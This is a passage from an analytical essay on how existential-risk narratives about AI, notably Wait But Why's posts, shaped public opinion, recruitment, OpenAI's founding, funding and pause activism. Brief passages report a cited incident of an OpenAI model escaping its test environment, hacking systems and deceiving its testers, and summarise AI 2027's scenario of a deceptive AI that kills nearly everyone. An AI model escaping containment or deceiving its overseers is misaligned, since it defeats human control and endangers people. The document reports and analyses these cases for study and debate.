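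Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

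The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also displaced other concerns, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings. The P values are adjusted for the large number of comparisons, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally considered significant.

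| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
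| Their impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result, a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, points clearly towards crowding out. It just missed statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. There is therefore little support for the fear that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or lost jobs.

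But people could report more worry about every problem at once in these ratings. A legislator with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among problems, and the experiments didn't test how either would choose. They also didn't test the effects of months of exposure.

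## Did popular accounts change readers' minds or bring people into AI safety?

In autumn 2016 Scott Alexander tested whether essays about AI risk, including one by Urban, made people more concerned about it. About three thousand readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, took part, and he published the outcome in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. The experiment is the most direct evidence of how Urban's writing affected readers' opinions, but it has some serious weaknesses.

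### Five essays and a placebo effect

Alexander had been writing an essay of his own and wanted to know whether an existing one was better. In his call for volunteers, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, he invited everyone, "especially especially people who think it's stupid". He told them they could stop reading whenever they liked, because holding a reader's attention is part of being persuasive. The last digit of each person's birth date decided the reading:

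- **0 or 1:** Wait But Why's "The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence"
- **2 or 3:** a draft of Alexander's own *Superintelligence FAQ*
- **4 or 5:** an essay by Lyle Cantor on Russell, Bostrom and the risk of AI
- **6 or 7:** an essay by Michael Cohen on extinction risk from AI
- **8 or 9:** an essay by Sean Carroll arguing that we may not live in a simulation, which had nothing to do with AI risk and served as a placebo

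Alexander posted all five on his site without their authors' names. Only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written the one they read, and 70% said they had finished it.

He gives the title of Part 1 of Urban's essay and doesn't mention Part 2. One commenter's complaint about a graph of "human progress" with no units also fits Part 1. He seems to have used only Part 1, in which case his readers never saw the balance beam, Turry or the promise of immortality. None of the questions he reported were about utopia or outcomes between utopia and extinction, so he measured worry about AI, not belief in the extinction-or-utopia view.

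His main question, chosen in advance, was how concerned people were about AI risk overall, on a scale of 1 to 10. Average concern rose by about 0.5 points. The four AI essays together raised concern significantly more than the placebo, but the differences among the four weren't significant.

Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. The table gives average answers across the experiment, on the same scale.

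| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

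Readers thought a takeoff within a year was the least likely step in the argument, both before and after reading. The case for only two outcomes, extinction or utopia, depends heavily on that step.

A month later, about two-thirds of the rise in concern remained. Alexander thought trying to persuade people might have "a modest but useful effect". He admitted that he might be reading too much into noise, but suggested that anyone who wanted an essay to send to friends might as well send Wait But Why's.

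### Reasons to discount the result

Only about 2% of the participants had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and 60% knew it at least fairly well. Urban's readers in January 2015 probably included far more newcomers. The most similar group in the experiment was the thousand or so people who had only "a little familiarity" with the subject. Their concern rose by 0.8 points, but Alexander didn't think this differed much from the overall rise of 0.5, given the smaller sample.

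People may also have given the answers they thought Alexander wanted. One participant admitted to feeling obliged to report some increase, because otherwise "I'd be showing myself up to be unacceptably unswayed by argument". Another reader asked whether the result would hold if someone "less beloved" ran the experiment. Alexander had tried to guard against this by giving only half the sample a questionnaire beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier score to raise. Both halves gave similar results, but a polite reader with no earlier score could still pick a higher number after reading an alarming essay. The placebo helps only if people didn't recognise it. Some were puzzled about what it had to do with AI, but others guessed at once that it was the placebo.

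A commenter who analysed the data counted 63.5% of Urban's readers as persuaded, along with 50.4% of those who read the placebo, an essay about simulated universes, but didn't explain the counting method. If the count is right, much of the movement among readers of the AI essays probably had little to do with the essays. By the same count, 7.2% of Urban's readers moved the other way, compared with about 4.5% for each of the other AI essays.

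Of the 3,627 people who completed the first questionnaire, 2,347 completed the second, a loss of 35%. This makes the one-month figure less certain, because people who had lost interest in AI risk may have been less likely to come back. The dropout can't explain the initial rise, which Alexander measured on the same day.

A month is also a short time for testing whether a change of opinion lasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports follow-up results for people whose opinions on other subjects had shifted in conversation with skilled human persuaders. In two of the studies, the effect was 7.3 percentage points immediately afterwards and 0.4 points, too small to detect, after a typical gap of ten months. Nobody knows whether the effect on Alexander's readers faded in the same way. He hoped to ask them again after a year.

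### Does it matter what the argument is?

Alexander's four AI essays differed greatly in length, tone and emphasis but had about the same effect. One of his commenters suggested that the arguments weren't persuading anyone, and that reading about AI risk for a while simply made it seem more important.

A later poll gives this idea some support. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each participant in the main round read one of eleven short arguments. Before and after reading it, they estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. For the ten real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

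The eleventh argument was a control. It was introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from bottom at raising estimates of doom, ahead of two real arguments, and participants rated it the third most compelling. A commenter under *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that it may be a compelling argument about music. That would explain its high rating but not why it ranked above two real arguments at raising estimates of doom. With about 45 people per argument, chance could explain the ranking.

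Counterarguments made more difference. In a small first round, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose overall. If this pattern holds more widely, one-sided essays may persuade partly because readers haven't seen the replies.

The way researchers ask the question matters too. Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans each one of four texts about AI risk, which took about three minutes to read, and then asked how it had affected their concern. In response, 79% said they were more concerned, about four times the share who raised their estimates in the AI Impacts poll. Wilson's texts were longer, but he also asked people to report their own change of mind right after reading something meant to change it. He had no control group, and 20 of the participants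 were his friends and family. As in Alexander's experiment, the differences between the texts weren't significant.

### Newcomers and experts

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him on stage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

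| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense, since people who already know an argument have usually taken it into account. But the participants had chosen to attend an evening talk about extinction, and the speaker helped write the study. The study had no control group, and only two experts changed their answers.

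Field found experts similarly hard to persuade. Before his survey's final questions, he randomly gave each participant a text by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a neutral news article about AI. None of the three warnings had a clear effect, but only 87 people reached this stage, so he could have missed a small one. Some participants disliked the extrapolated curves in the texts. One compared them to Kurzweil's habit of extending Moore's law until a chip has as many transistors as a brain has neurons. Urban's Part 1 makes a similar argument, so it may be more persuasive to newcomers than to the engineers whom people in AI safety most want to recruit.

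### Extinction and utopia as messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

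A forced choice like this ranks messages against each other, so a person could find the extinction warning convincing and still never pick it. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, and losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction.

In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals registered their reactions to scripts. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Participants then stopped dismissing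 talk of future catastrophe as scaremongering, and many were horrified.

Participants didn't believe an optimistic script's promises of rapidly improving health, longer lives and a transformed economy, which are milder versions of what Urban offered on the good side of his beam. Engagious gives no sample sizes, and focus groups can't show what the whole country thinks. Still, its results and those of Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it is hard to persuade the American public today of either extinction or utopia. AI Impacts also found that an appeal to expert opinion, on which Urban relied heavily, did worst of all the arguments it tested. A commenter suggested that this was because the text mentioned experts who gave extinction a 5% chance, well below the participants' own average of 24%.

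### How people found their way in

A small field needs few recruits, so an argument can help it grow even if most people are unmoved. In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues write of themselves and others in AI safety, "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and they suspect that this makes them unusual.

The best evidence about Urban's role comes from a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism (EA) and AI safety. The survey covered people who were doing, or might do, work to improve the very long-term future. An Open Philanthropy researcher read their accounts of how they first encountered EA or related ideas, such as existential risk, and sorted 217 cases by source. Half as many people credited Urban's blog, Wait But Why, as credited Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The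 researcher called the blog "surprisingly effective".

That is impressive for one blogger who mostly wrote about other things, but some of the credit belongs to Urban's post on choosing a career, which links to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Respondents cited both that post and his writing on superintelligence, and the published results don't separate the two. The results also concern people's first encounter with a set of related ideas, so someone who arrived through the careers post might have learned about AI risk elsewhere.

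The median respondent first encountered these ideas in 2015, the year of Urban's posts, at the age of 20. But Open Philanthropy had asked its advisers to suggest people who had come to their attention since 2017, and such people had typically been interested for two to four years by then. That method would produce a median of roughly 2015 even if Urban had never written about AI.

Personal contact mattered more than any blog. A friend, relative or other contact played some part in 79 of the 217 first encounters (36%). School and university classes introduced more respondents than Bostrom's work did. Personal contact was also the most common route into the EA movement in a broader survey that year, and by 2024 it and 80,000 Hours were the two most common.

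Individual accounts show that Urban's posts could introduce readers to AI risk. In the comments on Alexander's results, a reader using the name Unirt wrote that Wait But Why "was my first introduction to AI risk topic" and had led to more serious reading. Unirt had noticed the problems with the graphs but thought the main points still held. Wilson says several pieces by prominent AI safety authors strongly influenced him, but he does not name Urban. Muehlhauser's reply to the posts included a job appeal, so he evidently hoped some of Urban's readers might work on the problem.

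Unirt was answering a commenter called Deiseach, who had read the same essay for the experiment and hated it. She wrote that if it had been her first encounter with AI risk, she would have closed it after two paragraphs "as nonsense". People like her don't appear in surveys of the field. If the posts brought in 200 people and persuaded 2,000 other promising readers that the subject was silly (both figures are invented), Open Philanthropy could find some of the 200 but none of the 2,000.

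Some of the 200 would also have come anyway. In 13 of the 217 cases, people said they had discovered two parts of this world separately, such as EA and Bostrom's work, before learning that the two were connected. Open Philanthropy's researcher guessed that the true number was much higher, because the survey hadn't asked about it. Someone who comes across these ideas by two independent routes would probably have found them without the first one.

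Other people encountered Urban's writing when they were already interested in AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded an audio version of Part 1 for its course readings. The recording doesn't include Part 2, so students who rely on it won't hear the balance beam metaphor.

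## What did company founders, funders and campaigners do with the view?

A person who believes the first superintelligence will decide humanity's future can try to build it before someone more careless does, pay for research to make it safe, or try to stop everyone from building it. Elon Musk did all three. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research, in December he co-founded OpenAI, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause. He started another AI company, xAI, the same year.

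People who chose different courses often agreed about the stakes. They disagreed about what anyone could still change.

| Course | What its supporters also have to believe |
|---|---|
| Build it first | Someone will build it anyway, and a good outcome is likelier with a careful developer in the lead |
| Fund safety research | Researchers can solve alignment in time, and whoever builds the first superintelligence will use their work |
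| Stop it | Alignment won't be ready in time, and governments can enforce a halt |

### "Someone other than Google"

Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, published a two-part warning on his blog in early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that the machine could wipe people out without being evil, just as people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria any harm. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

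In the second part, Altman asked governments to monitor companies working on such machines, require safeguards and pay for safety research. He thought the machine might solve many of humanity's problems, or people might live forever inside computers, but he didn't think a good outcome was the default. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Muehlhauser and "especially" Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic six years later.

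By May, Altman had moved from regulation to building, and he now treated the danger of AI as a reason to join the race to develop it. In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some kind of nonprofit.

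In June he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Although the plan was meant to spread power widely, five people would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

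OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company with $1 billion in commitments. Musk had pushed for that figure because he thought $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. The announcement (OpenAI, 2015), written by Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be spread as evenly as possible. They wrote that both the possible benefits of human-level AI and the harm it might do "if built or used incorrectly" were hard to grasp, but they didn't mention extinction.

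In private, the founders worried at least as much about who would control AGI. Musk told Brockman in February 2016 that a victory for Google's DeepMind would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever raised the same worry about Musk, who wanted control of a planned for-profit company. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that his terms would let him become the dictator if he chose to. Brockman's *The OpenAI Mission* later listed three dangers, only the first of which resembles Turry: an AGI with badly specified goals, malicious people subverting an AGI, and an economy that grows without making people's lives better.

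OpenAI's founders took seriously the risk of a tyrant using superintelligence, which Urban had called the "Jafar Scenario" and set aside. They also believed in the threat of extinction. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018, adding that OpenAI shouldn't be willing to destroy the world in a close race.

In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. He said OpenAI existed because Larry Page of Google had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). He told the jury that he wanted a *Star Trek* outcome, not a *Terminator* one. Courthouse News reported him saying that AI could cure diseases and make everyone prosperous, "but it could also kill us all".

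Musk was describing events from eleven years earlier, in a case where stressing OpenAI's original ideals helped him. The emails from 2015 and 2016 confirm that he and Altman feared Google's lead. They give less support to the two-outcome version, because the danger that comes up most often in them is one company or one person having too much power. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026).

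### Should the careful share their plans?

Six days after OpenAI's announcement, Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that its founders might be making extinction more likely. He imagined a 1920s elite who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb. They designed a bomb that anyone could build from Model T Ford parts and sent the instructions to every household, even though a small mistake in assembly would blow up the hemisphere.

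Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs in many hands would hold back the occasional villain, just as decent people together hold back criminals. Alexander thought the more important contest was between two imaginary developers, Dr Good and Dr Amoral. Dr Good tests her AI for as long as safety requires, while Dr Amoral skips the tests to finish first, so he wins any fair race. Dr Good's best hope is that she has better researchers and knows things he doesn't. If she publishes everything, he can download her work and switch it on while she is still testing.

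Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. In that case, many people would have similar systems, and it would matter who owned them. But he expected a fast takeoff and a hard control problem. He wrote that if anyone at all had usable control over the first superintelligence under those conditions, it would be more than people had "any right to expect".

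He also said he would prefer constitutional government to Google taking over the world, but he thought a Google takeover "doesn't even weigh on the same scale" as the likely destruction of humanity. The extinction-or-utopia view therefore affects how much concentrated power people will accept. Someone who considers a lasting tyranny a minor disappointment compared with extinction will accept a good deal of it to get a more careful developer, while someone who thinks a tyranny equipped with AI could last a million years has much more reason to spread the technology around.

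The essay reached the people it criticised. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted, sent Musk the link, and Musk forwarded it to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Sutskever replied within the hour. He agreed that sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous if takeoff was fast and unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they came closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

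Sutskever's email is unusually direct evidence that Alexander's blog post reached company founders. It shows that Sutskever could accept Alexander's reasoning and keep building AI, but not that the post changed the founders' minds, since he may already have planned to share less.

Whether OpenAI made the world safer depends on how much its arrival hurried everyone else. Suppose that without it a careless company would certainly have won, with a 50% chance of extinction. A careful newcomer has a 40% chance of winning, and the risk if it wins is only 20%. The overall risk falls to

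$$0.4 \times 20\% + 0.6 \times 50\% = 38\%$$

But if the extra competition makes everyone cut corners, adding 10 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 48% and the newcomer has achieved almost nothing. If it adds 15 points, the total is 53% and the newcomer has made matters worse. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The founders soon felt pressure to hurry. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed an "overwhelming hardware advantage", and that with enough money it had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, later said in a survey of AI safety experts that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong.

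### Musk's money and Bostrom's institute

Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute came before the posts by Altman and Urban. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) carried the institute's announcement on 15 January, a week before Part 1 of Urban's "The AI Revolution". Musk said he was responding to an open letter in which leading AI researchers had called for work on "robust and beneficial" systems, which a researcher could sign without believing in extinction or utopia.

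The donation came after Musk attended a conference organised by the institute. Most of the money was for technical research and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015), which Musk also advised. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that the institute chose 37 projects. One received $136,000 to study how people could keep "meaningful human control" of AI weapons, which is a problem whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

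A further $1.5 million went to a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together. The University of Oxford said in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the grant would make its Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, the largest in the world working on responses to smarter-than-human machines. Eleven months after Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter, his money was helping to pay for Bostrom's research.

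Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, also funded the programme, and its reasoning is easier to trace to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* emphasises the danger Bostrom described in the book. Setting out a writer's argument and then making grants for that problem is much better evidence of influence than a famous person's tweet.

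Funding research sometimes meant funding an organization that was building AI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. That September, one of Musk's advisers reported that Altman had said Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, was "irked" by plans for a for-profit company and might give much more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit.

### The founder calls the blogger

In 2015, Musk telephoned Urban. According to Wait But Why, Urban then spent six months exploring Musk's world, which led to four long articles about Musk, Tesla, SpaceX and the way Musk thinks. World Science Festival's *Tim Urban* reports that Musk reads the blog and had asked for the articles, which it puts at 95,000 words and more than 4.5 million readers.

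Musk and Urban worked together again in 2017, on an article about Neuralink, Musk's company for connecting brains to computers. Musk announced the article in advance and tweeted that it was hard to find the time, "but existential risk is too high not to". Urban's post, "Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future", explained what Next Big Idea Club's *Elon Musk Wants Us All To Be Cyborgs* called the "genuinely shocking idea" that brains and computers might team up. Musk told the jury in 2026 that Neuralink's purpose was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis". This is a version of Kurzweil's answer to the danger, which is that AI can't turn against people if people have merged with it.

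Through their collaboration, Urban got access that few journalists had, and Musk got a sympathetic explainer with millions of readers. A writer who depends on such access may find it harder to ask whether his subject's companies make the danger worse. Musk had compared AI to nuclear weapons five months before Urban wrote about the subject, so the collaboration isn't evidence that Urban gave him his fear of AI.

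It is harder to tell whether Urban influenced Altman. Altman's first post came about a month after Urban's second, and the two have a lot in common. Altman's remark about washing off bacteria makes the same point as Urban's about getting a haircut, and both men mention living forever. But Altman named Bostrom's book as a source, and Urban had drawn on it too, so one would expect the posts to be similar even if Altman had never read Wait But Why.

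| Decision | Link to Bostrom | Link to Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's gift, January 2015 | Musk had publicly recommended his book | None, since the gift came first |
| Altman's warning, early 2015 | Altman recommended the book in it | Similar images and close timing only |
| Open Philanthropy's grants | GiveWell had set out his argument | None known |
| Founding of OpenAI, December 2015 | Altman had read him | None known |
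| Publicity for Musk's companies, 2015–2017 | None known | Musk asked him to write it |

Bostrom's influence on founders and funders is fairly well documented, while Urban's is best documented among readers who were choosing careers. But the record shows only that Bostrom's book was one cause among several. Altman and Musk also had commercial rivals, personal ambitions and a real acceleration in AI to think about.

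### Why nobody marched in 2015

For years, people who feared extinction from AI wrote research papers, signed open letters and talked privately to executives and officials. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that believed a small group of very clever people could save the world without asking for anyone's help or permission. Many in the field also feared that telling governments and companies that superintelligence promised godlike power might start a race to build it. The article argues that this worry was reasonable, because Bostrom's best-seller helped to inspire OpenAI.

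The hope of utopia also discouraged protest. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had begun by wanting superintelligence, and Urban hoped it would arrive in time to save him from dying. To people who thought it might cure ageing, stopping it for good would be a terrible loss. There was also little to protest against in 2015, when the best AI systems labelled photographs and Altman thought superhuman machines were probably decades away.

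ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed that. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the open letter that Musk signed, which asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories stopped. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and wrote that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die.

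PauseAI, a group that asks governments for an international pause in advanced AI development, started in the Netherlands in the spring of 2023 and held small demonstrations. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Campaigners could therefore quote the leaders of AI companies when arguing for a pause.

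In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public that argues for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. This was a large change of strategy for MIRI, which had spent the mid-2010s on mathematics that might make such a machine safe. Its leaders had stopped believing that the research would succeed in time. In the book, utopia remains possible in principle, but nobody alive knows how to reach it, so the practical message is now about extinction alone.

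A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed it, as did politicians and celebrities from the left and right. The statement's preamble mentioned people losing their economic role, freedom and dignity as well as their lives, so people who feared an outcome between extinction and utopia could also sign.

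On a Saturday in March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race. *Transformer* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men. Soares spoke, as did Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch. The protesters demanded that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else did too. This answered Altman's reasoning of May 2015, because a company can keep such a promise without losing its place in the race. But the promise is worth little unless companies can check on each other, and it would have to include Chinese developers.

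### A later story with two endings

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, was the closest successor to Urban's posts. Scott Alexander, one of the four, helped make it readable. It describes the near future month by month. An American company automates its own AI research, China steals a model, and late in 2027 the company finds signs that its best system is deceiving it. A small committee of company leaders and officials must then decide whether to slow down.

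The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee presses on, and by 2030 the AI has killed nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, researchers rebuild the system so that people can follow its reasoning, and the world gets cures, wealth and rockets to other planets.

*AI 2027* again gives readers extinction or something like utopia. But Turry's makers never knew they had a choice, whereas the outcome in *AI 2027* depends on a vote by people who have seen the evidence. The good ending is also less comfortable than Urban's, because the same few committee members end up with enormous power and the rest of the world has to hope they use it well. Its authors said they weren't recommending that path. Like the Turry story, the scenario illustrates how events might go, and its two endings aren't evidence that only two outcomes are possible.

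### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, between three and four in the morning, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside, and that he was carrying a document with AI executives' names and addresses, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He had published posts about existential risk from AI.

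He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, to which he pleaded not guilty in May. His public defender told Associated Press (2026) that he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger of AI and had acted in "a mental health crisis". In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge then set a preliminary hearing for August.

In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It said the man had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None openly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one that seemed ambiguous. PauseAI also said he had held no role in the group and attended none of its events. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that Stop AI, a separate group,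 also condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and hoped for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* questioned his call to de-escalate the rhetoric, since his 2015 post had described AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

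Some writers blame talk of extinction more directly. Tech Policy Press argued that fear of the end times can lead people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, and cited the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, who justified nearly twenty years of bombings as a way to save humanity from technology. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* discusses an earlier case, in which a co-founder of Stop AI gave up the group's commitment to nonviolence and assaulted another member. The group feared that he might get a weapon. He had said that almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth".

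The step from belief to violence in that case depends on the same simple weighing of harms that defenders of the view use for better purposes. If all of humanity is at stake, almost any other harm can look small by comparison. The view also draws attention to particular people, since it makes the fate of the world depend on whichever company builds superintelligence first.

But the calculation fails even on its own terms, because many companies in several countries are building advanced AI. An attack on one executive would stop none of that work, and it would discredit everyone asking for a halt. Most people who fear extinction also don't think ordinary morality depends on this kind of calculation. Mowshowitz, who expects AI to go badly, rejects such attacks in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

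PauseAI replies to the charge of radicalising people by arguing that without a movement, frightened people would still exist but would be alone, with nobody urging restraint or offering them something peaceful to do. *Transformer* adds that decades of dire warnings about the climate haven't led to the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably caused it. The comparison supports this defence, although few climate campaigners tell their followers that a named company may kill everybody within a few years.

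Two troubled men are too few to show whether warning that AI might end the world leads to violence. Millions of people have heard the warning and almost none have attacked anyone, so its average effect on violence must be tiny. It could still make a very small number of people more dangerous, but nobody has the data to measure that. Campaigners can control their wording, though. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut down AI development.

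### Extinction, or jobs and children?

Sherman now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, and he thinks campaigners should reach that subject by "side roads". *Transformer* illustrates this with a family in Ohio. The father worries about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is asking ChatGPT. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told *Transformer* that extinction isn't the message that will bring hundreds of people to a protest. This fits the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which jobs and children did best and existential risk came last. McCoy also thinks the same unaccountable investors and executives are behind the everyday harms and the extreme risk, so campaigns against either have the same opponent.

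Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects that a movement that takes on every cause may drop the one it started with. Protesters against data centres may win a ban on them, and politicians may then feel they have dealt with AI. He thinks the strongest assets of people who work on AI safety are their credibility as experts and the vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both. McCoy answers that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and organised groups will shape them.

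Both could be right, depending on the law. Keeping children away from companion chatbots would do nothing to slow a superintelligence, but a rule that lets inspectors into AI laboratories, or protects employees who report dangers, could help with both everyday and extreme harms. A coalition is more likely to help someone worried about extinction if its other members want laws that address both.

Poll results seem to conflict on how much the public cares about existential risk from AI. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited by *Transformer*, it came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Yet in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026).

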